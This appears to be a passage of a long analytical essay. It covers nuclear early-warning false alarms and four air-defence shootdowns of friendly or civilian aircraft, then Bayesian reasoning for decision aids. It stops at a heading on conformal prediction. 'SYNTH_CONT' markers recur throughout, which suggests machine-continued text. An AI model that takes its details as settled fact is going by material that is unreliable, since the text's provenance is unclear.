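By 1980 the United States relied on what the military calls dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with sensors that detect different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars detect the missile itself. This works because the same thing is unlikely to cause a false alarm on both kinds of sensor. Radar can register the Moon as a missile, and satellites can register sunlit clouds as engine heat, but neither error would show up on the other kind of sensor.

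A second radar of the same type would have been a much weaker check in 1960, because the Moon could have fooled it too. The first operational US satellite of this kind did not go up until 1971, so during the early alarms, officers had to look for inconsistencies in the radar data or wait for the lines to be restored.

Separate sensors are not enough if all their data pass through the same computer. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly, and the faults were in the systems downstream of them. Other command posts could detect these faults only because the satellites and some of the radars also sent data to them directly. A direct line to the sensors therefore protects against downstream faults, while a second kind of sensor protects against errors in the first.

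Confirmation also takes time. Wainstein and colleagues estimated that satellites could give perhaps 27 minutes' warning of missiles flying over the Arctic, and the radars about 15. A commander who waited for both would lose about 12 of the 27 minutes. The wait is still worthwhile for missiles from the Soviet Union, but much harder to justify for missiles from a submarine near the coast, for which older radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

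### How much did human doubt contribute?

After the 1980 alarms, Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater reached much the same conclusion. People did recognise the errors, but they usually had good evidence. In 1979 and 1980, the sensor data contradicted the display, and in 1960 the computer failed to predict any impact points. The 1983 case is the only one in which one person apparently rejected a warning before a different kind of sensor could confirm or refute it, and it has the weakest records.

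Alert procedures both limited and worsened the effects of false warnings. In 1961, they kept the bombers under control by requiring a second order before an attack. In 1980, they sent crews to their aircraft twice in four days because of false data. Hart and Goldwater defended the first of these alerts as a prudent way to protect the bombers, and it was easy to reverse. The second, on June 6, was harder to justify because NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault at the time.

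Such precautions may also alarm the other side in ways that officers at home cannot see. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might notice an American alert and respond with their own, and an official could not rule it out.

Political calm only partly explains why these false alarms did not escalate. The 1961 alarm came during the Berlin crisis, and the 1983 alarm came weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. In 1961, however, SAC had no intelligence reports of Soviet preparations for an attack, so its officers had reason to suspect their equipment. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that a false alarm could have gone worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, but none of the six cases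 fully tests his argument.

Officers can also doubt warnings too much. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing stray data might fail to respond to a real attack that followed. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, many officers took the June 1980 alarm less seriously than the one seven months earlier. They were right, but an enemy could cause several false alarms before an attack so that officers would discount the real one.

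Making the decision less urgent is safer, because a false alarm does much less harm when a force can wait for proof. Berger (1964), in *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963*, describes an expert group that advised the Air Force in 1960 not to rely entirely on a quick response to warnings. The group judged the chances of missing an attack, or of retaliating against one that was not happening, "too great". It preferred forces and command systems that could survive a first strike, because their commanders would not have to make a snap judgment.

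### The cases that are missing

The six alarms are a tiny and unusual sample. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors in 1979 and the first half of 1980. They counted another 147 about possible threats to North America, or nearly two a week. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the top-level conference, which would have included the president. NORAD estimated that its equipment also sent false messages two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980.

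Secrecy has hidden other cases from the public. The Pentagon kept the 1961 alert secret for four months, and SAC's 1991 history does not mention it. Outsiders learned only in 2012 of another false warning six days before the alarm of June 3, 1980. CBS News describes a solar storm in 1967 that disrupted military radars and radio while SAC was preparing more aircraft for launch. The incident became widely known only decades later, when researchers described it in a scientific journal. The public knows even less about Soviet and Russian alarms.

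A story repeated in many places can also look independently confirmed when it is not. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation publishes a widely copied list of nuclear mishaps that follows Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* wherever sources disagree. Websites that repeat the list add no new evidence.

The most serious bias is that every known case ended well. If one had ended in a nuclear war, few people would be left to study it. If each alarm had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a launch, six in a row would still end safely 53 percent of the time, so six safe endings cannot show that the danger was small. The cases are much better evidence of how warning systems fail, because the shared relay in Colorado was a flaw whether or not anyone launched. Evidence about alarms that ended badly has to come from conventional air defence, where crews did fire.

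## Why did air defences shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Inquiries have reconstructed four cases in which an air defence crew fired on aircraft that posed no threat. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. On March 22, 2003, a US Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, killing its crew of two. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing 176 people. On December 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornet fighters over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected and survived.

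All four crews had a radar that was tracking the aircraft, and all four believed that it was attacking.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot battery, 2003 | Iranian unit, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sensors held | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A descending aircraft that gave no IFF reply | An airliner, but in the wrong direction | Two returning jets, with some signs that they were friendly |
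| What the screens showed | Course and speed on the large displays, height only on small ones | The symbol for a missile aimed at radars | A target coming from the southwest | Two "unknown" contacts |
| What was down | No known link failure; the ship could reach headquarters | Direct links to battalion headquarters, and one set of IFF codes | The link to the coordination centre | IFF at times, and a data network earlier that evening |
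| What the crew believed | A diving F-14 fighter | A missile coming straight at them | A cruise missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Time to decide | Less than a minute at the end | About one minute | Not clear, but the airliner flew for only about three minutes | Enough, according to investigators |
| Orders | Could fire at a target showing hostile intent | Could fire in self-defence | Hold fire without approval | Reportedly, fire at anything not identified as friendly |

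### An airliner that seemed to dive

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings show that the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, IFF and missile control, correctly registered the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and answering radar queries with a civilian code.

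The crew's mistake began with a single IFF reply. An operator queried the new contact and received a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had aimed his query at the area around the airport, and the equipment stayed set to receive replies from there until someone changed it by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator never received the reply again, and the ship's main radar never registered it, but he announced the contact as an F-14 and it kept that label.

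One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the airline schedule but found nothing, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late.

The Vincennes could reach headquarters throughout. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, Captain Will Rogers reported an approaching F-14 and said he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. His superior agreed but told him to warn it first. His superior's approval did almost nothing to check the identification, because he had the ship's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. The aircraft did not answer the warnings. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to support the identification.

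Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending by 1,000 feet per mile, which at the airliner's speed would have been more than 6,000 feet a minute. The recordings show that it was climbing at an average of about 1,600 feet a minute. The petty officer's console would have shown the height increasing, and so would the console of the senior officer who passed the report to Rogers. The senior officer did not look at his console, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. Rogers was watching the large displays, which could not show height in real time, and he had set his to follow the speedboats. He decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

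Medical experts advising the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject or misread information that does not fit. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of the team that should have checked the reports.

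The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided whether Rogers fired, since an aircraft at that height could still attack and Rogers had almost no time left. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought this last report "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits the sequence of events better. Rogers had already held fire once for lack of supporting evidence, and the reported descent was the main new evidence he received afterwards, although the aircraft was also getting closer.

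Holding fire also carried risks. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the US frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Under new rules issued afterwards, captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In April 1988 another cruiser, the Wainwright, fired at and damaged an Iranian fighter that kept coming despite repeated warnings. Eleven weeks later Flight 655 also kept coming and did not answer. Airliner pilots who are not listening to the warning channel will not answer either, so silence was poor evidence of hostile intent. Local directives made the problem worse by labelling every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist ordered his staff to correct.

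The crew of the US frigate Sides, which was also tracking the aircraft, identified it as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. After the engagement, the Vincennes still reported that the aircraft had been descending, and Crowe first told the public that it had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The missiles had actually hit it at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

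### A battery without its own communications

The Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base after a mission over Iraq when the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, heading straight for them. The crew queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

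In this case, the first mistake was that the computer classified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

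The crew had about a minute to decide. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the false classification and the aircraft's destruction. The two figures may cover different periods, since the three minutes include the missile's flight. If the crew could have used even part of the extra two minutes or so, waiting might have saved the Tornado.

Both the Tornado and the battery had IFF problems. Coalition aircraft could answer queries in Mode 4, which was encrypted, and in Mode 1, which was simpler and unencrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, but nobody found firm evidence that it had answered any query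 during the flight. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. Loading them might not have helped, because a power failure could have disabled every mode.

The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly flights. The board believed that the poor connection might also explain the missing codes, and that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado. The Tornado's crew were following the published route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriots could fire.

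*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". This is consistent with the British findings, because the crew obeyed rules that were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Both measures are cheap, and either could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault and the need to use the procedures for flying without IFF, although the board found the instructions for that case misleading.

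### A radar turned by 105 degrees

In the early hours of January 8, 2020, Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. A Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and missiles, was one of the units guarding Tehran. By Iran's account, the crew moved it 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and failed to realign it with north. Iran's July 2020 report put the error at 107 degrees (Binnie, 2020), and later accounts put it at 105.

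An error like this rotates every target on the display by the same angle, so the radar can measure a target's distance correctly and still show it in the wrong direction. Flight PS752 was climbing away from the airport, which lay southeast of the Tor, but to the crew it seemed to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

Within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, the unit tried to report it to the air defence coordination centre. The centre never received the message, according to recorded information cited by Iran's investigators. It had cleared the same flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have spotted the mistake at once if the message had arrived. When no reply came, the operator decided that the target was a threat and fired two missiles.

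The operator's standing order was to hold fire unless the centre approved, which meant he should not have fired while the link was down. By Iran's account, he broke the order. Nothing in the equipment stopped him, so the rule depended entirely on him obeying it while frightened.

Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a forensic team that rejected much of this account as incomplete. In *Command and Control Failures*, the team criticises Iran for analysing only the operator's mistakes and leaving out his commanders. Iran never explained why the message failed, why there was no backup line, or whether anyone passed the civilian flight data to the unit. An Iranian general blamed jamming or an overloaded network. The team found no evidence of jamming, and neither did Tehran's military prosecutor. The team considered overload more likely, but noted that an outage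 should also have affected other units, and Iran has not reported that it did.

The Canadian team also argues that the unit's commanders very likely missed several chances to notice the misalignment, because four airliners had left the same airport since the vehicle moved. This argument depends on whether the Tor was switched on. Iran says it was on standby until 6:07 a.m. The last of the four airliners left at 5:39, and FlightGlobal notes that PS752 was the next to depart. If Iran is right, the crew could not have used an earlier airliner from that airport to discover the error. The Canadian team replies that Iran has offered no proof of the standby period and that a unit on high alert would probably have been operating. That inference is reasonable given normal military practice, but it is unconfirmed. Iran could settle the matter by releasing the unit's logs.

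The team's criticism of the command structure is better supported. The air defence plan was dangerous whatever the operator did, because it allowed civilian flights to continue while an attack was expected and relied on a single link to distinguish them from attackers.

### Super Hornets on their way home

The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its group. On the evening of December 21, 2024, the carrier's jets attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthi movement responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes, and that many of those on watch did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. The ship had operated with the group on only seven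 of the previous 45 days.

Several of the cruiser's sources of information were also failing. Friendly ships and aircraft use a data network called Link 16 to share their identity and position automatically. It was down from about 6 p.m. GMT until just after 9 p.m., according to the Marine Corps Times, and had been unreliable for weeks. It came back about two hours before the shots, though perhaps it was not working well. The IFF system had intermittent faults. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before they fired. The radar on the group's early warning aircraft also had problems.

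The watch in the combat information centre, where the crew directs combat, changed while the jets were coming back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. People on the ship also thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. An aircraft without a friendly label therefore looked like an enemy, although a crew with a broken IFF should expect to see friendly aircraft without labels.

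At about 11:25 p.m. GMT (early on December 22 in the Red Sea), the Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected. The second missile passed roughly 100 feet from a second jet, whose pilot had used his afterburners to get away. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

By then people elsewhere in the carrier group had information that contradicted the cruiser's. The group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that someone had labelled a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain could have ordered the cruiser to stop but did not do so for almost five minutes.

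The Navy's investigators concluded that people on watch across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes this finding and adds that the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The public version of the investigators' report is too heavily redacted to show exactly which data would have saved the aircraft.

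In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same general type, writes that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a correct encrypted reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar track. Another operator had recognised the jet from its radar signals, but reported it by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist. Eyer wrote nine months before the Navy published its findings and relied on people he does not name, so these details are less certain than the official ones. But they fit the official conclusion that the crew and the group had enough information.

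The investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also blamed the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The captain of the Vincennes fared much better, although his ship had killed 290 people. The main difference is that Crist judged Rogers by the facts that had reached him, whereas the Gettysburg inquiry judged its captain by the "totality of information" available. By that stricter test, Rogers's decision would have been hard to defend, since the correct height was on a console a few feet away.

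The stricter test is better for preventing accidents because it makes a captain responsible for how information moves through the ship. It would be unfair if it ignored faults that nobody had told the captain about. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy found the software problem affecting IFF on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. But the investigators concluded that this captain could have understood and reduced the problems on his own ship.

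### Two open cases from 2026

On March 1, 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. Everyone on board survived, and both governments acknowledged the mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published four days later while the investigation was still under way, reported conflicting accounts of the weapon used. Most blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but anonymous officials had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. Despite the article's title, there was no evidence that AI had caused the shootdown.

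On December 4, 2026, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched drones and missiles in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), a phrase the Pentagon said it would now use instead of "friendly fire". The investigation is open, and until its findings are published, neither case can show whether data were missing, somebody ignored them, or a link had failed.

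### How IFF fails

IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. A missing reply may mean that the aircraft is an enemy, that its transponder has failed, that the battery has the wrong codes, or that the ship's computer has lost the answer. The Patriot crew and the Gettysburg's watch both got no reply, but for different reasons. On the Vincennes, the equipment did receive a reply, but the operator attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

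These replies also serve as safeguards against firing on friendly aircraft. A valid Mode 4 reply would have stopped the Patriot from classifying the Tornado as a missile. Eyer writes that the Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. If the reply doesn't arrive because a transponder loses power or a message gets stuck, both safeguards fail and the system treats the friendly aircraft like any other target. Jamming and battle damage make such failures more likely.

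Navies have a reason to accept this. A rule that forbade firing until somebody had proved the target hostile would protect friendly aircraft with broken transponders, but it could let a real cruise missile through, and the Houthis had tried to attack US ships more than 200 times. A more modest improvement would be to show operators when IFF is failing. If the Gettysburg's screens had marked the two jets "unknown, IFF unreliable", the new watch would have known that the missing reply was very weak evidence that the jets were hostile.

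### Which failures could a better aid prevent?

The inquiries describe three kinds of cause, and software can help much more with some than with others. Either the crew did not have the data, somebody had the correct data but nobody used them, or the crew lost contact with the person who would have refused permission.

The Tornado is the clearest case of missing data. An aid could not have supplied the transponder's reply or the battalion's picture of friendly flights, but it could have shown the crew which data was missing, for example by displaying "no Mode 1 codes loaded" and "no flight data from battalion" beside the missile symbol. It could also have used criteria that fitted Iraqi weapons and shown that the classification might change within seconds. The crew might still have fired, since people who think a missile is about to hit them may not wait.

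The misaligned radar in Iran belongs partly in the same group, although its data were false rather than missing. Software could probably have caught the error by comparing the radar picture with the positions that airliners broadcast, because every airliner in range would have shown the same 105-degree difference. An enemy could fake these broadcasts, so they should not be enough to clear a target as civilian, but they would be enough to show that a radar needs realigning.

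A better aid could help most where the data were correct but nobody used them. On the Vincennes, the software only had to compare successive altitudes and display the word "ascending" where the captain was looking. In 1988, Crowe recommended that the Navy examine such a display, along with a way to separate crucial information from the rest. An aid could also have shown that the F-14 label was based on a single reply several minutes old, while the ship had received the civilian code repeatedly.

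On the Gettysburg, an aid could have kept one operator's correct identification attached to the jet when the radar lost and regained it, or halted the engagement after any report of "friendly" until someone dealt with the report. Either would require more reliable software than the ship had, because by Eyer's account the computer lost some of the correct reports. Another warning on a crowded screen may also go unread. The crew of the Vincennes had the correct height in front of them, so an aid would have to interrupt them when what they said contradicted the data, but rarely enough that they still paid attention.

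More automation does not always make a decision aid better. A second article on The Cove says the Vincennes crew had too much information and the Tor crew too little, and suggests that an automatic mode might have classified both airliners correctly. This is plausible for the Vincennes, because its recorded data were correct. It is much less plausible for the Tor, because a fully automatic system would have used the same misaligned radar and might have fired sooner. The Patriot's computer classified its target automatically, and the classification was wrong. Crews also tend to accept a machine's classification, which makes a wrong one more dangerous.

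Software can do least when a unit loses contact with the person who would have refused permission to fire. The coordination centre near Tehran probably would have stopped the attack on PS752, because it knew about the flight. A decision aid inside the vehicle could have supplied that information only if somebody had loaded the day's departures beforehand, and even then the flight might not have matched the list because it was delayed. A lock that kept the missiles from firing without the centre's approval would have saved the airliner, but in a real attack it would also have let an enemy disarm the unit by jamming its radio.

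Superiors may not stop a mistaken attack even when communications work. The Vincennes' superior was on the line and agreed to the attack, while the Gettysburg's superiors had the authority to stop that ship from firing but stayed silent. An aid could have helped on the Vincennes by sending headquarters the raw track, including the aircraft's height and civilian code, with the captain's request. The officer who approved the attack could then have asked why an aircraft reported as an F-14 was climbing away from an airport like an airliner.

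## How should an aid weigh missing evidence, and when should it hold back?

Clearer displays would have helped several of the crews who fired on airliners and friendly jets, but an aid also has to combine reports of different quality and allow for those that never arrive. This takes two separate calculations. The first estimates how likely an attack is. The second compares the harm of a mistaken shot with the harm of a missed attack, which depends on what people value and can't be determined from sensor data.

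### What one alarm proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Write A for an attack, N for no attack and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives:

P(A given E) = P(E given A) × P(A) / P(E)

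P(N given E) = P(E given N) × P(N) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

**odds of A after E = [P(E given A) / P(E given N)] × odds of A before E**

The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence appears during an attack than at other times. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe apply this form of the rule to attack warning in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*.

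Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 periods that an aid watches (the base rate). The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.001, or 990. An alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1:9,999 to about 1:10, a probability of 9%. In a million periods there would be 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Most alarms are false, even though the sensor is excellent, because attacks are so rare.

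The result is only as reliable as the base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for attacks well. The same alarm would mean a 1% chance of attack if the base rate were 1 in 100,000, and a 50% chance if it were 1 in 1,000. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such figures may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence to estimate them from. Standley and colleagues used records of wars since 1816 to put the chance of an attack on NATO at roughly 9% a year, in a calculation they call simplistic. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 1 in 100,000 for any given hour. An aid that used the yearly figure to judge one hour's alarm would greatly overestimate the chance of attack.

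The base rate should rise in a crisis, when attacks are more likely. But staff who have already raised it because of political tension should not also treat that tension as confirmation of an alarm, because that would count the same evidence twice.

An enemy can also exploit a low base rate. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an adversary could take advantage of a watch officer's belief that a surprise attack is unlikely, for example by encouraging the idea that a nuclear explosion was a meteorite. An aid should therefore keep updating its estimate, so that several strong, independent pieces of evidence outweigh a low starting figure.

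### When a second alarm adds nothing

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, to about 98 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

Now suppose both alarms come from one faulty feed. Once the first alarm appears, the second will too, whether or not there is an attack. The second alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of an attack stays at 9%. The 1961 outage, when one fault in Colorado cut off several lines, was a shared failure of this kind.

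Most real systems lie between these extremes. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the second. When the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second then has about a 10% chance of giving one too, instead of 0.1%. The second alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10, and the two alarms together give a probability of 49%, so a fairly small shared weakness removes most of the value of the confirmation.

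Poor sensors can still help a great deal if they are independent. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, analysed a hypothetical air defence system for the Pentagon. With four sources of identification, a rule that correctly declared half of the hostile aircraft hostile would also declare about 1% of friendly aircraft hostile. Adding three mediocre sources cut that to about 0.2%. Ralston assumed the sources were independent, but noted that a data network may only repeat what a similar sensor reported earlier.

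The same problem affects tracking. If two independent sensors each locate a ship with a typical error of 100 metres, averaging their estimates reduces the error to about 71 metres. If the second track is a copy of the first, the error is still 100 metres, but the software will display 71. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) found in simulation that the more the tracking errors were correlated, the more the software understated the uncertainty when it treated the tracks as independent. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), recommends covariance intersection, which combines estimates without assuming how correlated their errors are. It would leave the error in the example at 100 metres, but it loses some accuracy when the tracks are independent.

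Agreement from a second AI model is often weak evidence too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always identify it. Both studies used written questions rather than radar tracks, but a headquarters that asks three similar models about one image should still not count their agreement as three observations.

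### Silence as evidence

Silence is evidence and has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. If links fail in 50% of attacks and in 1% of quiet periods, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by 50. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this raises the probability of an attack to only about 0.5%. If an independent alarm has already raised the probability to 9%, silence raises it to 83%.

If links also fail in 25% of quiet periods, silence multiplies the odds by only 2, and the 9% becomes 17%. A dead radio can therefore be a serious warning at a well-protected headquarters but mean almost nothing in a trench near a jammer. An enemy can jam links routinely for months so that silence is nearly worthless as a warning by the time an attack comes.

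Working links are also evidence. If half of all attacks cut them, a link that is still up should roughly halve the estimated odds of an attack.

Software often ignores all this. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (2026), which describes a method for monitoring whether organisations comply with rules, makes the usual assumption that a missing report leaves the probability of an event unchanged. That is correct if reports go missing for reasons unrelated to the event. The paper acknowledges that the assumption fails when somebody withholds reports strategically, and in war somebody usually has a reason to do so.

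An aid that compares only "attack" with "quiet" can also go wrong because silence has other causes. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) distinguishes direct attacks on communications from collateral damage to them. Suppose that one night during a conventional war, staff put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1% and of conventional strikes near shared communication sites at 50%. Links would fail half the time in either case, and 1% of the time otherwise. Silence then raises the probability of a nuclear attack from 1% to about 2%. An aid with no category for the conventional strikes would report 34%.

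The absence of an IFF reply works the same way. In Ralston's example, which uses arbitrary figures, 40% of friendly aircraft and 90% of hostile ones give no reply, so a missing reply multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 2.25. If nine in ten aircraft in the area are friendly, the probability that this one is hostile rises from 10% to 20%. If a jammer is blocking every reply, the probability should stay at 10%.

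An empty radar screen can be evidence. *Split Happens!* (2022), a paper on tracking, treats the lack of a detection as evidence that an object is outside the area a sensor can see. If a radar detects 90% of aircraft in a valley, an empty screen cuts the odds that one is there to a tenth of what they were. If the radar is jammed and can't detect anything, an empty screen isn't evidence either way. An aid therefore needs a separate signal that the sensor is working, and it must record "looked and found nothing" differently from "did not look".

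### A track that nobody has updated

Tracking software alternates between predicting where an object has moved and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. When no measurement arrives, *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) keeps the predicted position and its uncertainty as they are. Some programs fill the gap with a plausible made-up measurement. *A Two-Block RNN-based Trajectory Prediction from Incomplete Trajectory* (2022) skips the correction instead, because a made-up measurement can add a new error at every step.

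For an object on a steady course, the uncertainty grows according to a simple formula:

**(position error now)² = (position error at last report)² + (speed error × time)²**

Suppose the last report gave a vehicle's position to within about 50 metres and its speed to within 5 metres per second in each direction. The position error is about 300 metres after one minute and 3 kilometres after ten. Turning and braking add more error, which in common tracking models grows with the cube of the time.

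The target's identity also becomes doubtful. After ten minutes, a circle whose radius is twice the error covers 113 square kilometres and contains the vehicle about 86% of the time. If there is one similar vehicle for every 10 square kilometres, the circle will also contain about 11 others, so a drone that finds a matching truck there has probably found a different one.

A single percentage can hide how little evidence an aid has. An aid might give 50% because its reports strongly conflict or because it has no reports. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, wants identification systems to show users uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. The transferable belief model allows some belief to stay uncommitted. For example, it might assign 0.3 to "hostile", 0.1 to "friendly" and 0.6 to "could be either". When someone has to decide, the model normally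 splits the 0.6 equally between the two, which gives a 60% probability of "hostile". The equal split is a weakness if most nearby aircraft are friendly, so the calculation must also include the base rate. The commander should still see the uncommitted 0.6, because it shows that most of the evidence is missing.

### What calibration promises

The calculations so far assume that an aid's probabilities are right. An aid is calibrated if 70% of the contacts it calls 70% likely to be hostile are hostile, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a user who has only a calibrated aid's output can do no better, on average, than to act as if its probabilities were true. A different action may still turn out better for a particular contact.

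An aid can be well calibrated and still be inaccurate. Simeone gives the example of a program that ignores its input and always reports the base rate. If one contact in ten is hostile and the program reports a 10% chance of hostility every time, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling hostile contacts from the others.

An aid's calibration also holds only under particular conditions. Suppose jamming raises the false-alarm rate of the sensor in the first example from 0.1% to 2%. An alarm now means a 0.5% chance of attack, but an aid that still uses the old rate will report 9%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why radar operators may not notice such a change. When the unwanted echoes differ from those in the training data, an AI detector's average confidence tends to overstate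 its accuracy. Operators can't simply count the errors, because the true identity of each echo is rarely known in time.

Zang and colleagues instead compare the mix of outputs in the field with the mix of labels in the training data. In their tests on measured radar data, this estimated accuracy better than the existing methods did. It is a promising way to notice when a detector is going wrong. But the mix of outputs can also change because the enemy has sent more aircraft, so a warning should prompt a check of the detector rather than automatic distrust.

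### What conformal prediction promises

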